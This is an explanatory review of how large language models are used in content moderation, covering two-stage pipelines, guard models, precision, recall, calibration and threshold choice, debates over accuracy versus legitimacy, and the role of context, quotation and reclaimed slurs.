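# Accuracy, contextual understanding and robustness in content moderation by large language models

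## How language models moderate content, and what is asked of them

Content moderation means finding posts, comments, images and videos that break a platform's rules, and deciding what to do about them. People cannot check everything that users upload, so software has long done part of the job. Most of this software consisted of small classifiers, each trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples to recognise one kind of unwanted content. Platforms are now passing more of the work to large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can assess whether a post breaks a rule when given both in writing.

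Two events in 2026 mark the change. Google's Jigsaw unit is closing Perspective API, a free service that has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026 and customers will get no direct help in migrating. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool". In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement on its apps to more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described these systems as built on large language models. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

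Platforms want language models that moderate content to be accurate, understand context and be robust. Suppose the rules forbid insulting other users, and one user writes to another, "You're an idiot and nobody wants you here." This comment is a violation, meaning content that breaks the written policy being enforced. The target then posts, "He told me 'you're an idiot and nobody wants you here', so I'm taking a break from this group." This post repeats the insult word for word, but it is a complaint about abuse and should stay up. After the first user's comment disappears, he posts the same insult with altered spelling, "ur an 1d10t and n0b0dy wants u here".

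Accuracy means catching most violations without removing innocent content. Contextual understanding means judging an item by who says it, to whom, where and why, as well as by its words. Robustness means giving the same verdict when someone rewords or respells a violation but keeps its meaning. The three overlap, because removing a victim's complaint (a failure of context) and missing a respelled insult (a failure of robustness) are also errors of accuracy. But these errors lower an accuracy score only if the test contains such posts, so a system that makes both can still score high on a test of ordinary insults and chat.

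Fixing one kind of moderation error seems to make another more likely. A filter that ignores differences in spelling and flags anything resembling an insult is more likely to flag a complaint that quotes the insult. If the filter allows quotations, abusers can put their insults in quotation marks. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), which predates the company's language-model systems, gives an example with three images that look nearly the same. The first shows a false headline about public health, the second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the third has two small changes of wording that make the headline true. The software should treat the screenshot like the original and leave the corrected headline alone. Matching images too loosely would, according to Meta, remove millions of innocent posts, but matching them too strictly would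 miss the screenshot.

Improving one of these properties need not degrade the others, because a careful human reader gets all three of the posts about the idiot right. Whether automated systems can do the same is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how a system is built and where in the process it is used.

### One post's path through the pipeline

If the victim's complaint appeared on a large platform, a small, cheap system would probably process it first. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms typically reserve the language model for grey areas such as sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026).

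*Filter-And-Refine*, by TikTok engineers Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), reports figures for a working system of this type for video. Its first stage, the router, holds a bank of known high-risk videos. The router converts each new upload into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the content, and passes the video on only if its embedding is close to one in the bank. This removes 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that can also process images judges the rest, and the whole system costs 1.5% as much as running that model on every video. In live tests on twelve kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and its precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) improved by 19%.

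Those results are good, but the language model never receives what the router drops, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss violations this way. They also drew the 50,000 videos for their offline evaluation from the router's output, so violations the router had already discarded could not lower the score. Someone trying to evade moderation therefore only has to fool the less capable router. In the running example, the complaint would probably reach the language model because it contains an obvious insult. The router is more likely to drop the respelled version.

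The operator chooses how many cases the first stage passes to the second. Chatbot filters use the same two-stage design. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), for example, pairs a model of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion, which handles the cases the small one is unsure about. When the confidence the small model needed to decide alone was raised from 0.95 to 0.99, the share of prompts sent to the larger model increased from 43% to 62%, and the quality of the verdicts also improved.

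In the process Meta described in 2022, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. The victim's complaint is a natural candidate for review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) bases the choice between machine and human on the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of a person's time. In its simplest form, the rule is to hand a case to a person when the model's chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of a review. If a mistake costs twenty times as much as a review, a person should take every case in which the model has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance is hard to know because a language model can be confident and still be wrong.

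Meta ranks cases for human review by potential harm, speed of spread and likelihood of being a violation, rather than by order of arrival. Software also routes cases to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A routine complaint about a rude comment scores low on all three criteria and may wait a while.

If the platform removes the complaint anyway, its author can appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people, but for a single removed post it says only that the user can still appeal. Kath and colleagues describe language models helping at this stage too, by summarising long threads for reviewers and drafting the explanation that the user receives.

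They also label the examples used to train the cheap classifiers, which will tend to inherit any errors in those labels. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which models tuned with human feedback, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much text as abusive, while models tuned only to follow instructions labelled too little. Those models are several generations old, and the direction of the error may well differ in current ones.

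### Three kinds of automated moderator

Perspective API is the best-known example of the older toxicity classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the *New York Times*. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The customer picks a threshold, the score above which an item counts as a violation. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the comment is severe. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, a higher share than in any real comment section.

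The service takes no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues trace several of its known failures to this. It has labelled counter-speech (replies that push back against hate) as hateful, and it has missed abuse that depends on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The service was also not robust. *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes earlier work in which rearranging the words of a sentence changed its score without changing its meaning, and in which well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered the scores of hostile messages.

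A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Its developers usually fix the list of forbidden content during training, and the operator gets a verdict against that list. The alternative is to give a general-purpose model the written policy in its prompt, along with the item to be judged. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this setup formally. The input joins an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C into one text. The output is a label (violation or not), a probability for that label, and the written reasoning that led to it.

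The systems below, apart from the general models, are ones that Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited with their standard outputs.

| Moderator | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | A short text on its own | Scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as threat and insult |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta's guard model) | A text | Safe or unsafe, with a category from a list of 14 hazards |
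| WildGuard (the Allen Institute for AI's guard model) | A user's request and a chatbot's response | Three yes-or-no answers: is the request harmful, is the response harmful, is the response a refusal |
| ShieldGemma (Google's guard model) | A text and a written policy | The probability that the text violates the policy |
| General model with the policy in the prompt | An instruction, a written policy, the text, and any context the operator adds | A label and, on request, a probability and a written reason |

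The categories overlap. ShieldGemma, for example, is a guard model that also takes a policy in its prompt. It also shows how a system built to produce words can produce a score. Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a raw number, with higher numbers for more likely words. When the model is asked whether a text breaks the policy, it assigns a number y to "Yes" and n to "No", and the probability of a violation is exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)). If y is larger than n by 2, the probability is about 0.88. TikTok's system calculates a score in the same way, which lets its engineers change the threshold without retraining.

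The form of a model's output matters to whoever runs the system. With a score, an operator can trade missed violations against wrongful removals by moving the threshold, whereas a bare "unsafe" label has that tradeoff built in. A written reason gives a reviewer or an appellant specific claims to dispute, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision than it appears to be. Chance and Chang found that adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed models' justifications more than it changed their decisions.

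The input matters more for contextual understanding. An operator can change a language model's rules by editing the policy in its prompt, whereas changing an older classifier's rules requires new labelled examples and retraining. The prompt can also include the thread, the author's relationship to the target and the norms of the group. Our victim's complaint is easier to recognise when the previous comment is included. Platforms may not supply all of this context, and a model without access to the thread has to rely on the comment's words alone, as Perspective did.

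### Users' posts and chatbot messages

Companies use these moderators to check what users post to each other and to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. With a chatbot, the system checks a user's request before the chatbot answers it, or the answer before the user receives it.

Moderating posts and moderating requests to a chatbot are different tasks, even though they share software. A post has an author, a target and an audience, and the moderator usually has to judge how it affects the people who read it. A request to a chatbot is an attempt to get something, such as instructions for a weapon, and the moderator has to judge whether providing it would do harm. Typing "You're an idiot" at a chatbot injures nobody, but a polite request for help in stalking someone is dangerous to fulfil, even though it may contain no offensive words.

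Chance and Chang's audit shows what can happen when a moderation model is used outside the setting it was built for. They tested how systems handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, on 300 social media posts annotated by members of the relevant communities. WildGuard, which was built mainly for conversations between people and chatbots, flagged all the reclaimed uses as harmful requests. It also flagged nearly all the hostile uses, so it barely distinguished between the two. The test was somewhat unfair because the posts were not requests, and the researchers had to treat "harmful request" as meaning "hostile use of the slur", but an operator using WildGuard on a social network would have to do the same.

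Moderation tools have also been used to build and test language models. Of 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used Perspective, a tool for moderating comment sections, to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter their training text. A chatbot trained on text filtered by Perspective could then score well on a safety test that also used Perspective, with the tool's mistakes counted as successes in both the filtering and the test. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also retrained it without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Researchers will not be able to repeat this comparison after 31 December.

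Evidence from chatbots is still hard to do without, especially on robustness. Research on guard models concentrates on jailbreaks, which are requests reworded to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Chance and Chang note that the wrongful flagging of legitimate speech has had comparatively little attention. Jailbreak tests can show how easily rewording defeats a type of model, but they are a much poorer guide to whether the same model would wrongly flag legitimate speech, such as a victim's complaint.

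## Accuracy: missed violations, wrongful removals and the threshold between them

A moderation system can be wrong about a post in two ways: it can miss a violation, or it can flag something innocent. To measure how often it does each, researchers run it on items whose correct answers they already have and count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are violations that the system flags, and false negatives (FN) are violations that it misses. False positives (FP) are innocent items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are innocent items that it leaves alone. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

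- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all violations that the system flags. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is 1 minus recall.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are violations.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of innocent items that the system flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when precision and recall are both high.
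- Plain accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items, the share of verdicts that are right.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many innocent items the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actual violations, whereas the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that are flagged. When violations are rare, a system can have both a tiny false positive rate and poor precision.

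### One million posts, two thresholds

Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are violations. That makes 10,000 violations and 990,000 innocent posts. Suppose the same system gives these results at a strict threshold and at a looser one:

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Violations caught | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 500 |
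| Innocent posts wrongly flagged | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 80% | 49% |
| F1 | 80% | 65% |
| Plain accuracy | 99.60% | 98.96% |

At the looser threshold, the system wrongly flags only 1% of innocent posts, but there are 99 innocent posts for every violation, so more than half of the posts it flags are innocent. Overall accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, obscures this problem. A system that flagged nothing would judge 99% of these posts correctly, slightly more than this system does at the looser threshold, where it catches 9,500 violations.

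Loosening the threshold catches 1,500 more violations and flags 7,920 more innocent posts, or about five for each extra violation. That is probably worthwhile if the violations are threats of violence, but not if they are mild insults. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of 13 models on identical items, calculates a weighted error per post as (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of posts that are violations and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful flag. In this example, the two thresholds have the same weighted error when λ is about 5.3, and the looser one is better for an operator who sets λ higher. In 2025 Meta made its thresholds stricter for some kinds of post by raising the confidence its systems need before they remove them.

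Test sets for moderation models often contain about as many violations as innocent items. Precision on such a set does not carry over to a real feed, because it depends on prevalence:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

If half the posts were violations, the looser threshold would have a precision of 99% instead of 49%, and its F1 would be higher than the strict threshold's (97% against 89%) instead of lower. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on a balanced test would therefore give the worse F1 in use. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found, in another field, that the threshold that maximised F1 rose sharply as the events to be predicted became rarer. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports an extreme case in which 505 of the 520 items in one benchmark concerned crime and none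 were safe. Maximising F1 on that set pushed the threshold for crime down to 0.025, since flagging everything would produce very few false positives.

By definition, recall and the false positive rate do not depend on prevalence, but they can still change when a classifier is applied to new data. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) gives an example from software engineering. Based on its error rates on a balanced benchmark, a classifier should have had a precision of 77.9% on a second collection, in which 31.5% of the items were positive. Its actual precision was 71.7%, because the false positive rate had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%. A platform therefore has to label a sample of its own posts to measure its precision.

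### Moving along a curve and having a better one

Lowering a threshold can add flags but never remove any, so recall and the false positive rate rise together in any model. This creates a trade-off between missed violations and wrongful flags. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve.

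A better model has a higher curve, meaning it catches more violations at the same false positive rate. Switching to it can reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals. So when someone reports that catching more abuse meant removing more innocent posts, it matters whether they changed the model or only the threshold.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a change of threshold. Between two versions of this Polish guard model, precision rose by about one percentage point, while a measure of the whole curve stayed high for every variant. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a better curve, with its larger model gaining recall without losing precision. A better curve can also come from different training data. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model for Taiwan, one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and the other on data in which unsafe items were as rare as in real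 use. The second had slightly lower recall and higher precision. Its curve was also better over most of the range, with higher precision than the first at the same level of recall.

Two models with nearly the same F1 can catch very different shares of harmful requests under the same limit on false positives. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own guard model, Iris, with seven other open models on conversations between people and chatbots. On users' requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, had 88.5%. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. With a limit of 10%, they caught 88.6% and 87.3%.

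The test follows the policy Iris was trained on, which presumably gives Iris an advantage, but DeepSeek's fall from 87.3% to 46.6% does not depend on the comparison with Iris. The fall seems to come from how reasoning models produce scores. A model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict tends to give a score very close to 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. Its mistakes therefore get much the same scores as its correct verdicts, and a higher threshold discards both.

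In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) stopped models after each token (a word or piece of a word) of their reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Reasoning made their guard model more accurate overall, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold.

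Telling a model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain can be a partial remedy. When Chegini and colleagues gave one reasoning model this instruction, its recall at the 1% limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on a set of chatbot messages. The effect of reducing reasoning varies among newer models. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues at the 5% limit, less reasoning raised the share of harmful requests caught by DeepSeek from 46.6% to 55.1%, but lowered it from 51.2% to 41.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

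Even the 5% limit on false positives is far too lax for a large social network. If 1% of posts were violations and Iris kept the same error rates, then in every million posts it would catch 7,860 violations and wrongly flag 49,500 other posts, a precision of 14%. Platforms have to operate at strict limits, and many benchmarks don't include results for them.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If it gives a set of posts a 0.9 probability of being violations, nine in ten of them should be violations. Calibration lets an operator calculate a removal threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as missing a violation, the system should remove a post only when the probability of a violation is above 0.9. But if the model is overconfident and only six in ten of the posts it scores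 at 0.9 are violations, four in ten removals at that score will be wrongful, when the operator expected one in ten. The rule for human review in *LLM Performance Predictors* is also unreliable when the model is poorly calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

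calibration error = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right. It gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 65% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guard models on 12 datasets. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Every model's average error was above 10%, the level beyond which they consider calibration poor. The lowest averages were 14.4% for WildGuard on users' requests and 11.4% for MD-Judge on chatbots' responses. The models were mostly overconfident.

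The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw numbers by a constant before turning them into a probability. In the earlier ShieldGemma example, "Yes" led "No" by 2 and the probability of a violation was 0.88. Dividing by 2 reduces the lead to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Posts keep their order, so the error curve does not change. Hu found that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues found much less benefit, with WildGuard's calibration error on requests falling only from 14.4% to 14.0% and MD-Judge's rising from 11.4% to 14.5%. The likely reason is that Hu chose the constant on half of a pool of items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues chose it on one small dataset and applied it to the others.

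Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose half the items in a test set are violations, and a score of 0.9 correctly means that the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. On a feed where only 1% of posts are violations, the odds for the same score fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, assuming that violations and innocent posts are otherwise like those in the test set. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the items were toxic, so the scores need a correction for prevalence before anyone reads them as probabilities.

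A model can be well calibrated without being useful for moderation. If 1% of posts are violations, a model that gives every post a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish violations from other posts. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

### Which way guard models lean

Accuracy and F1 do not show which kind of error a model makes more often. In Hu's test, which draws about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B classified 83% of items correctly and gpt-4.1-mini 85%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

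*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of guard models on this point. It uses 1,993 English and Chinese prompts sampled from two public collections. The unsafe prompts, 57% of the total, cover nine kinds of risk and include ten techniques for getting past safeguards. Four reasoning models answered the prompts, producing 5,000 usable sets of prompt, written reasoning and final answer. Three larger models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote and had to quote the words that justified the label. People who relabelled 1,000 of the sets largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

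Wu and colleagues then ran 18 guard models on all three parts and compared false positive rates with false negative rates. They describe the balance of errors for 11 of the models:

| Balance of errors | Models | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrongful flags | ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, LlamaGuard-2 | 49%, 60%, 70% |
| Mostly misses | LlamaGuard-1, LlamaGuard-3 8B, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard, GPTSafeGuard | 40%, 73%, 67%, 86%, 86%, 87% |
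| Roughly even | PolyGuard-8B, YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 91%, 88% |

PolyGuard-8B had the most balanced error rates on prompts, with a false positive rate of 9.1% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best on the harder parts, with false positive and false negative rates of 15.8% and 13.7% on written reasoning, and 14.8% and 10.6% on final answers.

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look because more than half the prompts are unsafe. A system that flagged every prompt would score about 70%, and at least five of the 18 models scored lower than that. PolyGuard-8B's precision of 92% also depends on the share of unsafe prompts. If only 1% were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 9%.

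The table also shows that LlamaGuard-2 tends toward the opposite kind of error from its predecessor and successors, so a platform that upgrades its guard model may see its main problem change from wrongful flags to missed violations.

Other tests show the same leanings for LlamaGuard-3 8B and GPTSafeGuard (OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard), but not for ShieldGemma. LlamaGuard-3 8B missed 34.5% of harmful items in Hu's test. In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, GPTSafeGuard flagged only 4.8% of safe requests, and its F1 implies that it missed about a third of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma 9B over-flagged in *TRACE* but missed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's test. Hu attributes these misses to ShieldGemma's policy, which covers only four kinds of harm, fewer than the benchmark does. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, also suggests that ShieldGemma flags too little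 at its usual threshold of 0.5, because its F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1.

In *TRACE*, the 2B version of ShieldGemma had higher recall than precision and an F1 of 49%, so its precision must have been below 49%. Picking prompts at random would have done better, which suggests that the set-up did not suit the model. Small details of a set-up can have a large effect. Hu asked general-purpose models to answer (A) for "flag" or (B) for "do not flag". Swapping the letters reversed the balance of errors in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that he tried. A platform should therefore measure a model's balance of errors using the platform's own policy, prompt and threshold.

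### Huang's argument that accuracy is the wrong target

The legal scholar Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers have put too much effort into accuracy. Platforms are unelected but hold great power over speech. Huang thinks they need legitimacy most, meaning that users have good reason to accept how platforms use that power.

Huang bases his argument on a distinction between easy and hard cases. Most cases are easy. They have clear answers, and users want them decided correctly, quickly and openly. A case is hard if the facts or context are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or the wording of a rule defeats its purpose. In one hard case, Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, applying its ban on child nudity to a picture of historical importance. Reasonable people disagree about such cases, as annotators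 do when they label them, so Huang thinks it makes little sense to score the verdicts as right or wrong. He would instead judge the platform on whether it gives good reasons and lets users take part in the decision.

Huang adds that higher accuracy takes more money and time. He argues that large language models would add little on easy cases, because older classifiers already handle those reasonably well and are faster and cheaper. On hard cases, he says, the models fall short of human experts. He would rather use them to separate hard cases from easy ones, draft explanations, find background for reviewers and talk with users who appeal.

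The premise about cost is only partly true now. Huang worried that a model would have to process tens of thousands of words of rules with each post. Iris doesn't take a policy as input or generate text, and it runs on a single graphics processor. The general-purpose models in the same test used 5 to 14 times as much computation per item. However, Iris is less flexible, because changing its rules means retraining it. Two-stage systems like TikTok's cut costs in a different way and keep the gain in accuracy.

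Huang also warns that platforms could spend enormous sums on a tiny gain in accuracy. But a small percentage gain can affect many posts. In the example of a million posts, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2% without losing recall would raise plain accuracy by less than one percentage point but prevent 7,920 wrongful removals.

Huang's plan for finding hard cases relies on the model's confidence, which works for only some models. When Hu simulated sending the half of the items with the lowest confidence to human reviewers, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. No large platform could have people review half of its posts. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the confidence of one model, Laya, was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Low confidence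 may also mean only that the model lacks information, not that people would disagree. Huang acknowledges that models can be overconfident and that their confidence doesn't always match human disagreement, but his plan still depends on models whose confidence is reliable.

Explanations are a weak point too. Wu and colleagues compared the wording of guard models' explanations with the evidence in *TRACE*, and the best model's overlap score was under 15%. Paraphrasing lowers this score, so it may understate the quality of the explanations, but it gives little support to the idea that explanation is these models' main strength.

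I think the claim that hard cases have no right answer is true of some of Huang's categories and false of others. There may be no correct verdict to measure against when two values conflict, as with the photograph, but there often is one when the facts are missing. For example, the thread shows that the victim is making a complaint, so a system that removes it has made an error that researchers can count.

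By Huang's own standards, legitimacy also depends on error rates. He puts accuracy first among the requirements for easy cases. He says that a system with 99.99% accuracy would still be worrying if its few errors fell mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities. Detecting that pattern requires measuring error rates for each group. His argument works well against relying on a single accuracy figure, but it gives no reason to stop measuring error rates.

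Fair procedure also needs low error rates. If one in ten people whose posts were wrongly flagged appealed, the strict threshold in the example would produce 198 appeals per million posts and the looser one 990. More appeals leave reviewers less time for each. Appeals against removal also don't help the targets of abuse that the system missed.

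## Context: when the same words can be abuse or not

The victim's complaint repeats the insult word for word, so those words alone cannot show that one post is abuse and the other is not. The difference lies in the context, of which there are several kinds:

| Kind of context | Example | Can a moderator find it in the post alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the text | "Smoking 20 f*gs at once is insanity" is about cigarettes | Yes |
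| The conversation | "Keep the hell out" answers a question about a film title | No |
| The speaker's identity | A slur comes from a member of the group it targets, or from an outsider | Only if the author mentions it |
| The purpose | Someone quotes an insult to report it, rebuts it, or uses it ironically | Sometimes, from quotation marks or phrases like "he told me" |
| Current events | A line comes from a new song or this week's news | Only if the model's training covered it |

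The cigarette remark comes from a corpus collected for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a study of slurs. Perspective's score for it was 0.7 higher than the share of annotators who wanted it reported, even though the word "smoking" makes the meaning clear. A better model could avoid that error, but no model can avoid such errors when the context is missing from the input.

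Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send this to a 13-year-old, or an older sibling might send it about a surprise present. A moderator that receives only the message has to treat both alike. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such messages are innocent. Flagging them all produces 70 errors and flagging none produces 30, so even a perfect reader of text would get at least 30 wrong. In general, if q is the share of a text's uses that are violations, the lowest possible error rate is

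Σ (share of posts with that text) × min(q, 1 − q)

This limit applies at every threshold. Catching all the abuse in those 100 messages means flagging all the innocent messages too. To avoid this trade-off between recall and wrongful flags, the moderator needs more information, such as the sender's age and relationship to the recipient.

### How much the conversation changes

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), the source of the film example, measured how often seeing the previous comment changes raters' judgments. One group of raters labelled 10,000 news-site comments in isolation, and a new group labelled them with the previous comment in view. The toxic-or-not label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. One reply accused another user of "innate bigotry and racism" after that user complained about foreigners ruining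 the environment. In the first group, 70% of raters called the reply toxic, but nobody did in the second. With the previous comment in view, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%.

Toxic comments are rare, so a change in about 5% of labels can remove most of the apparent violations. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report that raters called 7.2% of these replies toxic without the previous comment and 1.2% with it. The raters who saw the previous comment had been selected for accuracy, so the added context may not explain the whole fall.

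Most systems still classify comments without the parent comment or thread, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Results from adding context have been mixed. *Context Matters* (2025) found that classifiers detected abusive replies substantially better when they also used the tweet being answered. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites F1 gains of 2 to 6 points from adding earlier comments, article titles or usernames, but also cites studies in which generic context had no effect or made results worse. Tests on ordinary comments will tend to understate the benefit. When Xenos and colleagues added the previous comment to Perspective's input, its error fell clearly only on the minority of comments that people rated differently when they saw the context.

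### Quotation and counter-speech

A post's purpose is often at least partly clear from its text. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and a victim who quotes an insult is mentioning it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this distinction on hateful statements paired with expert-written replies that repeat some of the statements' wording to rebut them. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 8.9% of the replies as hateful and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score did worse, with error rates of 20% and 37% respectively.

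The researchers also asked the models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it answered this question incorrectly, compared with 4.5% when it answered correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

Sabadin and colleagues ran a harder test on newer guard models using HateCheck, a suite of short posts written to expose such mistakes. It includes contrasts such as "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". The harmless posts in their test resemble hate speech because they quote it, deny it, name a group, swear or reclaim a slur. The hateful posts contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives the English results, with the area under the ROC curve in the last column. This is the chance that a randomly chosen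 hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Model | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

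The larger Qwen3Guard model made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one, so better contextual understanding did not reduce recall. PolyGuard's curve is only slightly better than the larger Qwen3Guard's, but PolyGuard operates at a very different point, where it misses almost no abusive posts and flags most of the harmless ones. An operator could probably avoid many of those wrongful flags by raising the threshold, which would lower recall somewhat.

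None of the models matched the people who checked the test suite, who averaged 99% accuracy across the two groups. That figure overstates human accuracy because the English suite kept only posts on which most annotators agreed. The guard models were also used outside their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation should look at what a message does instead of the words it uses. All three authors disclose ties to a company that sells this kind of detection, and they have not tested whether such systems do better.

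Irony is harder to recognise from the text, particularly between friends. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which many prominent drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults, partly to practise coping with real hostility, and a toxicity score cannot take into account that both sides are enjoying the exchange.

### Reclaimed slurs and the identity of the speaker

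Whether a reclaimed slur is abusive can depend on who uses it. Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators labelled the posts containing slurs associated with their own communities. They saw only the text of each post, and said whether they would want it reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group and if its author did not.

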